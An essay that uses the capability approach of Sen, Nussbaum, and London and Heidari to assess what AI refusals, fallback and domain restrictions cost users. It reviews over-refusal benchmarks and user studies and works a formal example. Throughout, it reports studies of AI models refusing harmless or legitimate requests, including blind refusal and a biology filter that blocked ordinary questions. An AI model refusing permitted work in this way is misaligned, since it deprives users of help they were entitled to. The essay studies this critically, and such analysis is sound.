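# Measuring what AI refusals and restrictions cost users in real freedoms

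## What real freedom means, and how AI systems restrict it

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants decline some user requests. Their developers, and sometimes governments, also block whole subjects for ordinary users or restrict the strongest models to a select few. Developers defend these limits on the grounds that they prevent harm. The losses to affected users are harder to define. The capability approach, a framework in philosophy and economics, offers one way to describe them, because it judges how well people live by what they are really able to do and be.

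The approach goes back to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what people who care about equality should want to equalise. His answer was "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, feed oneself and take part in the life of the community. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on the same idea.

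### Sen's bicycle

*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983), a lecture on how to define poverty, uses what is now the standard illustration, a bicycle. A bicycle is a commodity. One of its characteristics is that it provides transport, which gives someone who can ride it an ability to get around that she would otherwise lack. Getting around may then give her pleasure. Sen thought the ability came closest to what we mean by a standard of living. Someone may own a bicycle but be unable to ride it. Pleasure is only a mental reaction, and a cheerful person may be happy without being able to move around at all.

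The literature now defines a functioning as something a person does or is, such as cycling to work or being healthy. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, from which she chooses one. *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of why combinations matter. A poor single parent could take a job with long hours, or she could stay at home and look after her children properly, but she cannot do both. A list of her opportunities taken one at a time would not show this.

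Measuring functionings alone would also miss whether a person had a choice. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both are equally short of food, but only the person fasting could have eaten.

Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how far a person can turn a resource into a capability. For a woman who owns a bicycle, they may be personal (she never learned to ride), social (custom forbids women to cycle) or environmental (there are no decent roads). Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, compare owning a bicycle in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, to owning one in a desert.

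An AI system is a resource, like the bicycle. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to explain an eviction notice. Contesting the eviction is a functioning, and whether she has the capability to do it depends on whether she can follow the answer, get to a court and find a defence in the law. For this reason, Ratti and Graves, who write about medical AI, make conversion factors central to judging such tools.

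Access to a chatbot is therefore not itself a capability. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, argued against a similar proposal to call the natural environment a "meta-capability". She argued that the environment is a precondition of every capability, but not itself a real opportunity to do or be something. By the same reasoning, a refusal takes away a means. The tenant loses a capability only if she has no other workable way to reach the same end, or if the other ways would require her to give up something else she values.

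### Permission and real freedom

A citizen may have the right to vote, and nobody may be stopping her, but she can't vote if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. The Stanford entry uses this case to distinguish formal freedom, which is permission to do something, from substantive or real freedom, which is being able to do it.

*Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) draws a related distinction between negative freedom, the absence of restraint by other people or the state, and positive freedom, what a person can actually choose to do. Low wages can leave a worker hungry without violating his negative freedom.

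If freedom means only permission, most AI refusals don't seem to restrict it. A tenant is still legally allowed to learn about evictions after a chatbot refuses to discuss them. Whether the refusal reduces her real freedom depends on her circumstances. Sen still gave weight to negative freedom, or freedom from interference by others. He accepted that deliberately violating someone's freedom may be especially objectionable, beyond the loss of options it causes. A refusal policy is deliberate, whereas a missing road may be nobody's decision. It is debatable whether a company interferes with anyone, in Sen's sense, by withholding part of its own product.

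Byskov, Kramm and Östlund, in *Capabilities as Substantive Opportunities and the Robustness of Conversion Factors*, count an opportunity as real only if nothing and nobody impedes the achievement. This standard is demanding for AI systems whose refusals can depend on wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The test questions were artificial, so the result has no direct bearing on what users lose, but it suggests that a single refusal or answer is a poor guide to whether an option is really available.

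Sen's 1987 lecture also considers options that a person would not have used anyway. In standard consumer theory, someone who loses every option except the one she would have picked is as well off as before. Sen objected that she has less freedom even if she chooses the same thing, and that whether this harms her is a separate question. The point matters in practice for AI, since a record of refused requests leaves out users who never raise a subject because they know it is off limits.

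Freedom also includes being able to pursue goals that don't serve one's own good. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treated well-being and agency as two ways of seeing a person, neither reducible to the other. Well-being freedom is the freedom to pursue one's own well-being, and agency freedom is the freedom to pursue any goal one values. Somebody who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice uses agency freedom in a way that reduces their well-being freedom. A chatbot that declines to help a reporter plan a trip into a war zone might protect her well-being while restricting her agency freedom.

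### Why income and satisfaction mislead

Sen argued that neither how much people have nor how content they are is a sufficient measure of how well off they are, though both are simpler to ask about than real freedom. People use similar measures when they talk about AI products.

Sen objected to using income to measure advantage because people differ in what they can do with it. A disabled person may need far more money than others to move about as freely. He made the same objection to the "primary goods" of the philosopher John Rawls, a broader list that includes rights and opportunities as well as wealth. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in this approach because it treats the goods themselves as the advantage and leaves out the relation between goods and persons. A richer country can also have a lower life expectancy. In 1984, according to figures Sen cited, South Africa had a national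 product of $2,340 a head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. A survey showing that everyone has the same chatbot subscription would likewise measure what people have rather than what they can do with it.

Satisfaction is a flawed measure for a different reason, which is that people can feel satisfied while lacking important freedoms. Sen imagined a disabled man who is cheerful by disposition. A measure of happiness would show no disadvantage, even though he cannot get about. People can also come to want less because of hardship. Sen described landless labourers and overworked servants who come to terms with their lot, so that their deprivation hardly shows in what they feel or desire. He still counted happiness as one functioning among others.

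A user study, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), found that explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Irritation at single refusals generally did not lower people's overall rating of the system. On Sen's argument, such ratings reveal little about users' freedom, since a person who has learned not to ask about her medication may be quite content with her chatbot. The study did not set out to test whether users adapt in this way.

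Sen left open which capabilities matter most and wanted the people concerned to decide. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including health and control over one's environment. She holds that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum level of each, though Ratti and Graves remark that it is unclear where that minimum lies. She also separates internal capabilities, the traits and skills a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which are those skills plus the political, social and economic conditions that let the person use them. A trained biologist whose AI tools stop answering questions about viruses keeps her internal capability, and any loss would be in the conditions that let her use it.

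Neither thinker's framework implies that more options are always better. A tenth brand of washing powder adds almost nothing to anyone's freedom, and some philosophers count the ability to kill as a capability so that an assessment can treat it as a bad one. Taking an option away may therefore be a serious loss, no loss at all, or the purpose of the rule.

### The forms a restriction takes

The most visible form of restriction is the open refusal. Someone asks whether she can take two common painkillers together, and the chatbot replies that it cannot help with medical questions. If it deflects instead, it writes a friendly paragraph about the value of talking to a pharmacist, without saying that it has declined to answer. A diluted answer is even harder to spot. For example, a user asks the system to check a tenancy agreement for unfair terms, and it makes general remarks about leases but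 skips the clause that matters. She may then believe she has what she needs, whereas after an open refusal she would at least know to look elsewhere.

Under fallback, a less able model answers in place of the one the user chose. Anthropic introduced this on a large scale with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system sends certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Claude Opus 5 as the substitute for biology, and *Behold Mythos!* notes that a message tells users about the switch. A student who asks how a virus enters a cell still gets a reply, and for homework the weaker model may do just as well. On a research problem near the limit of the stronger model's ability, the user could lose nearly as much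 as from a refusal.

A domain restriction closes a whole subject or kind of use, regardless of the individual request. The technology site Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5's biology filter caught questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. One disease modeller found that it fired in new coding sessions where the only input was the word "Hello". Anthropic's reasons were that biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harmful ends, and that with models this strong it no longer trusted a narrow block on requests closely related to weapons. The forms of restriction overlapped in this case, since the filter closed the subject and users then met fallback.

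Verified access loosens restrictions for people who prove their identity or profession. A pharmacist who uploads her licence might get overdose thresholds that the same system withholds from a worried parent. Similarly, Axios reported that Anthropic would give a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Credentials then work as a social conversion factor, so two people with the same question and software have different real options.

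Finally, a developer may withdraw a model, by choice or on a government's order. A blind man who relies on that model to read his post aloud might then have to use a replacement that is worse at reading handwriting. A test of refusals would not detect this loss, because no system refused him anything.

Over-refusal, the main term in the technical literature, is narrower than all this. It means refusing a request that the system should have answered, and studies differ on how to decide which requests those are. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which tested ways of steering a model's behaviour while it runs, counted refusals of harmless prompts from two test sets and found that several of its methods raised the refusal rate by 10 to 18 percentage points. Harmlessness is a sensible standard, but it does not measure what users lose. A chatbot that refuses to write a rude limerick has over-refused,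 though the refusal has almost no effect on anyone's life. A virologist may lose weeks of work to a refusal that was correct, given what the developer could know about her.

### What exists, and what is missing

The central claim is that some restrictions reduce what users can do and be, and that we can assess this loss. A restriction may still be worth having for the harm it prevents, even if some users lose a good deal.

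Several parts of such an assessment already exist. Sen and Nussbaum supply the concepts, and Ratti and Graves have shown how to use them in audits of medical AI. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives a formal model of when an AI system expands a person's real freedoms. There are many refusal tests, but Kireyev (2026) observes in *RAW* that they evaluate the model and leave out how users respond. As of December 2026, no standard method appears to combine these parts, so researchers cannot yet calculate a loss of capability from a measured refusal rate.

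Kireyev's own study comes closest to measuring how refusals affect users. Models sometimes refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one, so he could use the logs of 15 chatbots to compare what people did after a refusal with what they did after an answer. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. This measures engagement, which matters to the companies running these products, but it can be misleading as a measure of freedom because a refusal can also lead people to send more messages. In one group, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, and Kireyev traced it to persistent people retrying the refused request.

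## What refusal tests count and what they miss

Unlike Kireyev's study, most refusal research involves no users. Researchers collect prompts they consider safe, send them to a model, label each answer as a refusal or not, and divide the number of refusals by the number of prompts. A model that declines 20 of 250 safe prompts has an over-refusal rate of 8%. The result depends on which prompts the researchers chose and on who or what labelled the answers.

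### From XSTest to the 2026 audit

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand that are worded like dangerous requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program) or where to buy a can of coke. They added 200 unsafe questions, such as how to kill a person, to catch models that answer everything. Three of the researchers then sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A partial refusal mixes the other two, as when a model objects to killing time at the airport and then suggests ways to pass it.

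Meta's Llama 2, run with Meta's original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues thought the models were reacting to single words such as "kill" rather than to the whole sentence.

Their study also shows that the measured refusal rate depends heavily on the labelling method. Labelling the responses by hand, they found that Llama 2 fully or partly refused 59.6% of the safe questions. The rate was 48.4% when a simple program searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and 36% when GPT-4 labelled the responses. The program also wrongly counted GPT-4's condolences over a dead hamster as a refusal. All three methods ranked the models in roughly the same order, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single rate.

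Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant it was. That makes sense for a test of refusals, but it means a useless answer counts the same as a helpful one.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of the XSTest questions, and writing harder ones by hand takes time. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, violence and self-harm, and then rewrite each one as five harmless requests that sound risky. Three other models voted on whether the new prompts were safe, and 80,000 passed. The team estimates that fewer than 2% of these are harmful. They left Claude 3 Opus out of the voting because it was too cautious, so the "safe" label depends on which three models voted.

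Cui and colleagues also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful ones for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Cui and colleagues concluded that most models become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds. If so, ordinary users' losses result largely from protecting other people.

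*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on XSTest, OR-Bench and two other test sets. It found almost no relation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones (a correlation of -0.03). This casts doubt on the idea that a model must refuse more harmless prompts to give fewer harmful answers. On OR-Bench, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

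The two studies define safety differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Cui and colleagues count a response to a toxic prompt as safe when the model refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas also accept a harmless reply, such as one that corrects a hateful premise. However, their two AI judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly about harmful answers (0.36). That disagreement weakens their result, because such noise tends to hide a correlation. Still, the results for models like Qwen-2.5-7B suggest that a developer can keep both kinds of error low, at least on these prompts.

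The audit also shows that a model's over-refusal rate depends on the benchmark. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but 1.6% of those in XSTest. The European model Teuken refused more on XSTest (11.1%) than on OR-Bench (4.6%). Al Hasan and Biswas used only English prompts and did not test proprietary systems such as Claude or ChatGPT.

### Longer conversations

XSTest and OR-Bench consist of single questions, but someone writing a novel or studying for an exam may ask a chatbot twenty in a row. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each and tests four open-weight models on them. In one scenario, a student of German wants sentences translated, and the first is a question about buying weapons on the dark web. Translating the question is harmless, even though the question would not be harmless on its own.

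Compliance fell as the conversations went on. The most compliant of the four models, DeepSeek-R1, went from fully complying with 70% of the prompts to 56%. The least compliant, Qwen2-VL, went from just under 40% to 27%. These are running averages over all the turns so far, so compliance in the last few turns must have been lower. DeepSeek-R1 had refused only 3.9% of the same team's single questions, fully or in part, but those questions were easier because they were harmless without any background.

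Part of the decline may come from the way Yuan and colleagues ran the test. By their description, the models received the scenario only with the first prompt, and each later prompt came with up to four of the model's own latest answers. By the twentieth turn, a model might have had little to indicate that it was helping a language student. A chatbot that has access to the whole conversation could do better, so the exact figures may not apply to everyday use. Even so, a low refusal rate on single questions is weak evidence that a model will keep helping a user throughout a long piece of work.

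### Requests to break a bad rule

XSTest and OR-Bench count a refusal as a mistake only if the request was harmless, so they do not cover people who have good reason to break a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests how models treat such people. It calls a rule "defeated" when something undermines the case for obeying it, and defines "blind refusal" as refusing to help someone break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

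The 1,290 cases fall into five groups. In the control group, the rule is just and deserves to be followed. In the second, the authority behind the rule is illegitimate, as when a shopkeeper wants to get around a military junta's curfew. In the third, the rule itself is unjust or absurd, such as a 1996 ban on six-foot satellite dishes that now stops people from installing laptop-sized ones in a place with no other internet service. The fourth group covers good rules that officials apply unfairly, as when inspectors fine one street vendor for having no permit and ignore dozens of others on the same block. The fifth covers justified exceptions, such as a hiker who crosses private farmland because a flood has closed the only public trail.

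Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote each case as an informal message from someone asking for help. The cases covered 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. Automated checks removed any case where a reasonable person might defend the rule, or where the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse. The team then sent the messages to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 labelled the answers without information about which model had written them.

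The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade defeated rules (about 14,650 of 19,430) and 95.8% of the requests to evade just rules. So they distinguished somewhat between the two, but a gap of about 20 percentage points is small when the defeated rules are supposed to be obviously bad.

Some of these refusals may be due to the risks of dual-use information. A separate check flagged 57.4% of the defeated-rule cases as requiring inherently dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computers. The models still refused 59.6% of the remaining cases, where that risk should not arise.

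Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to evade defeated rules, while a small version of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7%. Much of Grok 4's helpfulness was general permissiveness, since it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade just rules. Pattison and colleagues judged that Claude and Gemini did best, though no model often helped users evade defeated rules while rarely helping them evade just ones.

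In 57.5% of the answers about defeated rules, the model engaged with the reason against the rule. In the junta case, it might consider whether the junta had any right to declare a curfew. The model did this almost as often when it refused (56.5%). Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and decline to help anyway.

The engagement figure is probably too high. Two reviewers checked 200 of GPT-5.4's labels. They agreed closely with it about whether a model had helped, with kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On engagement the scores were only 0.59 and 0.51, and GPT-5.4 tended to mark engagement where the reviewers did not. This problem affects the 75.4% refusal rate much less.

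Inventing the cases lets researchers set the facts, whereas with real messages they would seldom know whether the rule was unjust. The reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 200 cases. But when a real tenant says her landlord is singling her out, a model has only her word for it, and the test does not capture this reason for caution. The cases also leave out disputed rules, and the team spread the cases across a grid of rule types instead of sampling what people actually ask. So 75.4% is not an estimate of how often chatbots turn away people with good reasons in everyday life.

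Some of the categories are also debatable. The group of justified exceptions oddly includes a subtype for plain violations, and the example is a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work. Most people would want a chatbot to refuse him, though the automated checks may have removed cases like this.

The definition of refusal matters more for assessing real freedom. Pattison and colleagues counted an answer as help only if it contained advice the user could follow to get round the rule. They counted answers that offered sympathy or pointed to legal channels as refusals. Suppose a woman in the area without internet service asks how to hide a small satellite dish. One chatbot only declines. Another declines but tells her how to apply for an exemption, which she gets. Both answers count as refusals, even though the second helped her get online. The team also deliberately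 left out users who wanted to draft a complaint or consult a lawyer, so the results do not show whether models would help people fight a bad rule lawfully.

### How users react

Other research studies how people respond when a model refuses. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to 49,938 comparisons in which the user had sent a single prompt.

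Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Users favored ethical refusals somewhat more when they were longer or dealt with the substance of the prompt.

About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as sensitive. Many of these refusals look needless, but users could dislike them while losing very little. Pasch notes that many of the prompts were ambiguous or trivial, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in video games.

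Votes are a poor guide to what users lose in other ways too. Somebody who wants instructions for a crime will probably vote against a refusal, and that vote counts the same as anyone else's. Chatbot Arena also shows two models' answers together, so a user who voted against one model's refusal could often still get what she wanted from the other model. People who choose to compare chatbots may also not be typical users.

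*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, from September 2026, describes a controlled experiment with 599 people in the United States. Each person rated 18 prepared answers to general-knowledge questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of these answers were refusals, with or without a reason. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

People were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. They gave unexplained refusals about 1.2 on a five-point scale, and occasional refusals with a reason got only 1.9. Refusing some questions did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate.

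The refusals in this experiment concerned missing or conflicting information, so the results may not apply to refusals on safety grounds. The participants also had not chosen the questions and had no stake in the answers. Still, their preference for false answers is another reason not to measure loss by satisfaction. A man who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may be happier with a confident false answer than with a refusal, but he may then never call the pharmacist he might have called if the chatbot had refused.

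### Equal rates and unequal losses

Röttger and colleagues thought it reasonable to accept some over-refusal if it makes models much safer, since over-refusal does not obviously cause harm. Many of the refusals in their own test were plainly harmless. Of the 16 safe questions that GPT-4 fully refused, 13 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

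Al Hasan and Biswas give a different example, in which Llama-3-8B declined to help a user create a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. For someone with no other help, this refusal could be a real obstacle to taking part in public debate. An over-refusal rate gives it the same weight as refusing the question about James Bond.

Two models can therefore have the same refusal rate but impose very different losses on users. In OR-Bench, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 13B both refused 91.0% of the hard prompts, a high rate because Cui and colleagues had picked prompts that models refuse. On sexual topics, though, Claude 3 Opus refused 39.2% and Llama 2 13B refused 91.1%. The overall rates were equal because Claude 3 Opus refused slightly more in most of the other categories. Despite the equal rates, someone too embarrassed to ask a doctor about sex would probably have been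 much better off with Claude 3 Opus.

Breaking the refusal rate down by subject would help, but it would still leave out who is asking and what other options they have. Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same question about evictions and get the same refusal. A law student writing an essay loses an hour going to the library, while a tenant who has a hearing on Monday and can't afford a lawyer may lose her home. Models may also refuse some users more often than others, which would add to the inequality.

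The next-best route can also get worse over time. Pattison and colleagues point out that advice about getting round unfair rules has long accumulated in public forums, where one person's answer stays available to others. If people take their questions to private chats instead, and the chatbots refuse them, the forums stop growing. A refusal that does little harm today, because the user can easily find a good forum, might then do more harm in ten years. Their experiment did not test this prediction.

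Finally, a refusal rate can fall because users stop asking questions they expect the chatbot to refuse. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions a month, refuses all 100 that concern medication and answers the other 900. Its refusal rate is 10%. Users learn that it won't answer questions about medication, and a year later it receives only 20 of them a month. If it still refuses all of these and answers 900 other questions, its refusal rate is now 20 in 920, or about 2%.

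A fixed set of test prompts would not have this problem, because researchers send every prompt regardless of what users have learned to avoid. But it would still miss the 80 people who no longer ask. Some of them may have found a better source and lost nothing, while others may be taking their pills without the information they wanted. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to find people who have stopped asking and learn what they did instead, which none of these studies attempted.

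## A formal account of what a refusal takes away

To know what a refusal took away from someone, researchers would have to compare what she could do before and after it. *Beneficent Intelligence*, by Alex John London and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University, provides a notation for such comparisons. London and Heidari wanted to state precisely when an AI system benefits a person and when it wrongs her. Their model describes a person's options in symbols and sets two conditions for anyone who changes those options.

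### From resources to options

The model starts with x, a person's collection of resources, such as her money, housing and books. London and Heidari also count information, such as knowing that an employer is hiring, and any AI system she can get, for example by buying it. She has some choice over her resources because she can spend money or borrow from a library, so X is the set of all the collections she could have.

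Her personal characteristics, c, include her eyesight, her strength and whether she can read. Social conditions, s, include roads, public transport and customs. Together, c and s cover what the capability approach calls conversion factors. She may be able to change them over the years, but not at the moment of choosing.

She can also use the same resources in different ways. Each way of use is a function, f, and F is the set of those open to her. Her choice of resources and way of use gives her a combination of functionings, b:

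b = f(x; s, c)

London and Heidari give the example of an older woman who wants to read books of her choice. She needs a library, a way to get there, good enough eyesight, and the ability to read English. Custom must also allow her to travel and borrow books. If any of these is missing, she does not have the option of reading library books, however many the library owns.

The capability set, Q, contains every combination she could reach:

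Q = { b : b = f(x; s, c) for some f in F and some x in X }

The formula adapts one that Sen published in 1985. As Basu and López-Calva (2002) explain in *Functionings and Capabilities*, Sen instead used c for the step from a good to its characteristics, such as from a bicycle to transport. He accounted for differences between people through the ways of using goods open to each person. London and Heidari's version gives the person and her society separate symbols, which helps when deciding what to do about a loss. A wheelchair might help a woman who cannot get to the library because her legs are weak, but it would do little for a woman whose village has no road.

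London and Heidari decline to define freedom directly on Q, for instance by counting the options in it. They cite an argument by the economist Robert Sugden, which Garnett (2015) explains in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. Counting options requires deciding what makes two options different, and any way of deciding relies on assumptions about what people are likely to want. A blue car and a train seem to offer more choice than a blue car and a red car, although each pair contains two options. Someone who cared a great deal about colour might disagree. Sugden concludes that every measure of opportunity is biased against people with unusual aims.

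Garnett thinks this goes too far. He thinks we can use our reasons for valuing freedom to choose a measure, and that a good one would combine the number, variety and value of options. London and Heidari's two conditions avoid the dispute because they depend on whether certain options remain, not on how many there are.

### Minimum levels and personal values

The first thing London and Heidari look for in Q is whether it contains a decent life. They take Nussbaum's ten central capabilities and assume a minimum level for each. The list of these minimums is θ. For any combination b, the function r gives the level of each central capability that the person would have. Q* contains the options that meet every minimum:

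Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ }

Here ≥ means at least as high on every item in the list, so excellent health can't make up for having no control over one's surroundings. London and Heidari use "real freedom" only for Q*, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

The minimums are the same in every society and for rich and poor. They vary only with c, because some people have disabilities so severe that they could never reach the usual level of some capability, and their minimum for it is set lower. But a lower minimum is easier to meet, so it gives a severely disabled person less protection against someone who reduces her options.

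The account also considers what the person herself wants from life, using a function v that scores each combination separately on each of her goals. If she cares about her career and her family, v gives two numbers. Economists often use a single number, as Sen did in his formula, but London and Heidari object that this assumes people can trade any part of their lives against any other. They add that v should reflect a person's considered values, not passing wishes. For example, someone who gets drunk and wants to text a former partner may be acting against her own v.

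With separate scores, there may be no single best option. One option beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. M contains the options that nothing else in Q beats:

M = { b in Q : no b′ in Q beats b }

In his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*, Sen called such options maximal. A maximal option is not worse than any other, while an optimal one is at least as good as every other. A woman who must choose between a demanding career and time with her children may have two maximal options and no optimal one. Sen argued that this need not make her reasoning incomplete.

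Most people need their health and other basic capabilities to pursue their goals, so the options in M usually also belong to Q*. An exception may be someone who loves her work so much that she chooses to go without rest. London and Heidari would respect her choice if she could have taken time off. If she worked the same hours because she had no alternative, they would call her situation a moral failing that society should correct.

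### The two conditions

London and Heidari define an interaction as anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s. They give two conditions that an interaction must meet to be morally permissible. A set marked ′ describes the situation after the interaction, and ∅ is the empty set.

Condition 1: if Q* ≠ ∅, then Q*′ ≠ ∅.

In words, if a person had at least one option that met all the minimums, she must still have one. London and Heidari consider breaching this condition a serious wrong and note that Nussbaum would call it a human rights violation.

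They also admit that the condition is weak. It allows someone to remove almost everything from Q* as long as one option remains. They allow this because the minimums don't measure how well a person's life is going, and because she may accept losing some options in return for something else.

The condition does not cover people whose Q* was empty to begin with. In a footnote, London and Heidari add that an interaction should at least not reduce such a person's basic capabilities further. This matters for refusals because the poorest and sickest users may be the ones whose Q* is empty.

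Condition 2: for every b in M, there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).

This means for each of the person's maximal options, she must still have that option or one at least as good by her own values. An interaction may remove any number of inferior options. London and Heidari base the condition on respect. The choice among her best options is hers, and someone who takes one away without an adequate replacement partly makes that choice for her.

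Condition 2 is too strict when read on its own. A man whose main goal is to get rich by defrauding pensioners loses his best option when a bank blocks the transfers, but the bank has done nothing wrong. London and Heidari say that people are entitled to pursue their life plans only if they don't restrict the basic entitlements of others, but the formula leaves this out. A breach of Condition 2 therefore shows that someone has lost something she values, but not that the loss is unjust.

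### Trivial and meaningful benefits

London and Heidari use the same sets to classify benefits. A voice-controlled speaker lets its owner play music without reaching for her phone. This adds an option to Q, so it is a benefit, though a trivial one for most people. London and Heidari call this a "weak" benefit. Nearly every AI product benefits someone in this sense, and they worry that users will expect more from a product than it can give.

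A benefit is meaningful if it improves Q* or M. Their examples include a small business owner who can't afford custom software and uses a language model to build her web pages. If her business's success is one of her main goals, the model improves M. Another example is an older person in the early stages of cognitive decline who can keep living independently because an AI system helps plan meals and shopping.

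Two of the formal definitions have flaws. London and Heidari think the most significant benefits are those that lift a person above a minimum she could not reach before. But their formula for improving Q* requires a new option that is better than one already in Q*, and a person below the minimum has no options in Q*. Their formula for weak benefits is too generous. It requires the new set to contain an option at least as good as each old option, and some option in the new set to be better than some option in the old one. An unchanged set with one good and one bad option meets both requirements, because the good option is better than the bad one. These problems look easy to fix, and they do not affect the two conditions.

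The distinction also applies to losses. A chatbot's refusal to write a rude limerick removes something from Q, but most people's Q* and M stay the same. For someone who has made writing comic verse a central part of her life, the same refusal might damage M.

### A refusal as a loss of options

London and Heidari did not apply their model to AI systems that refuse requests, so treating a refusal as an interaction in the model extends their work. They discuss refusing to help only as a threat used to coerce someone, as when a carer threatens to stop helping an older woman unless she accepts a monitoring device in her home. They also warn that people who rely on an AI system for important tasks become vulnerable to its faults. A refusal could harm such people in much the same way.

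The simplest way to take this step is to treat a refusal as a change in X. The user loses every collection of resources that includes the answer, while her characteristics, her society and her ways of using things stay the same. A bare refusal therefore cannot add anything to Q, because whatever she can do without the answer she could also have done while it was available. It may leave Q unchanged if she can get the same information just as easily elsewhere.

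A refusal that directs the user to other help also gives her something, because information is itself a resource. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain a blood test but gives the number of a free nurse line the user had never heard of. The reply takes one thing out of X and adds another, and she may end up almost as well off as if the chatbot had answered.

### A patient and her lab report

Suppose a woman with kidney disease gets a new lab report every week and has to adjust her diet to it. She finds the reports hard to understand and wants a chatbot to explain them. She has two goals, staying healthy and spending time with her family, and each option gets a score from 1 to 3 for each goal, with health first. The minimum health score is 2, and no other minimum is at stake. For simplicity, the example uses the same health score for both r and v, which the full model would keep separate.

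With the chatbot's help, she has three options. She can read the reports at home, eat the right things and keep her weekends free, which scores (3,3). She can travel to a clinic every Saturday to have the reports explained, which is as good for her health but uses up the only day her family is together (3,1). Or she can ignore the reports and stay at home while her illness gets worse (1,3). The first option beats both others, so it is the only one in M. Q* contains the first two.

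The chatbot then refuses to discuss medical results, so she loses the option (3,3). Condition 1 still holds because the clinic keeps her health above the minimum. Condition 2 fails because no remaining option scores 3 for both goals, so she has to choose between looking after her health and seeing her family.

Neither of the two remaining options beats the other, so both are now in M, which had only one member before the refusal. The number of maximal options has gone up although she is worse off, so counting them would be misleading.

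Now suppose she can't afford the clinic, so (3,1) is unavailable and she starts with only (3,3) and (1,3). The refusal leaves her with only (1,3), which is below the minimum for health, so Q* is empty and both conditions fail. If instead she already knows about a free nurse line that explains the reports as well as the chatbot does, she loses nothing.

| Her situation | Options with the chatbot's help | Options after the refusal | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
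|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can afford the clinic | (3,3), (3,1), (1,3) | (3,1), (1,3) | Holds | Fails |
| She can't afford the clinic | (3,3), (1,3) | (1,3) | Fails | Fails |
| She can afford the clinic and knows of a free nurse line | (3,3), (3,1), (1,3) | (3,3), (3,1), (1,3) | Holds | Holds |

The chatbot receives the same question and gives the same reply in all three situations, so a refusal rate would not distinguish them.

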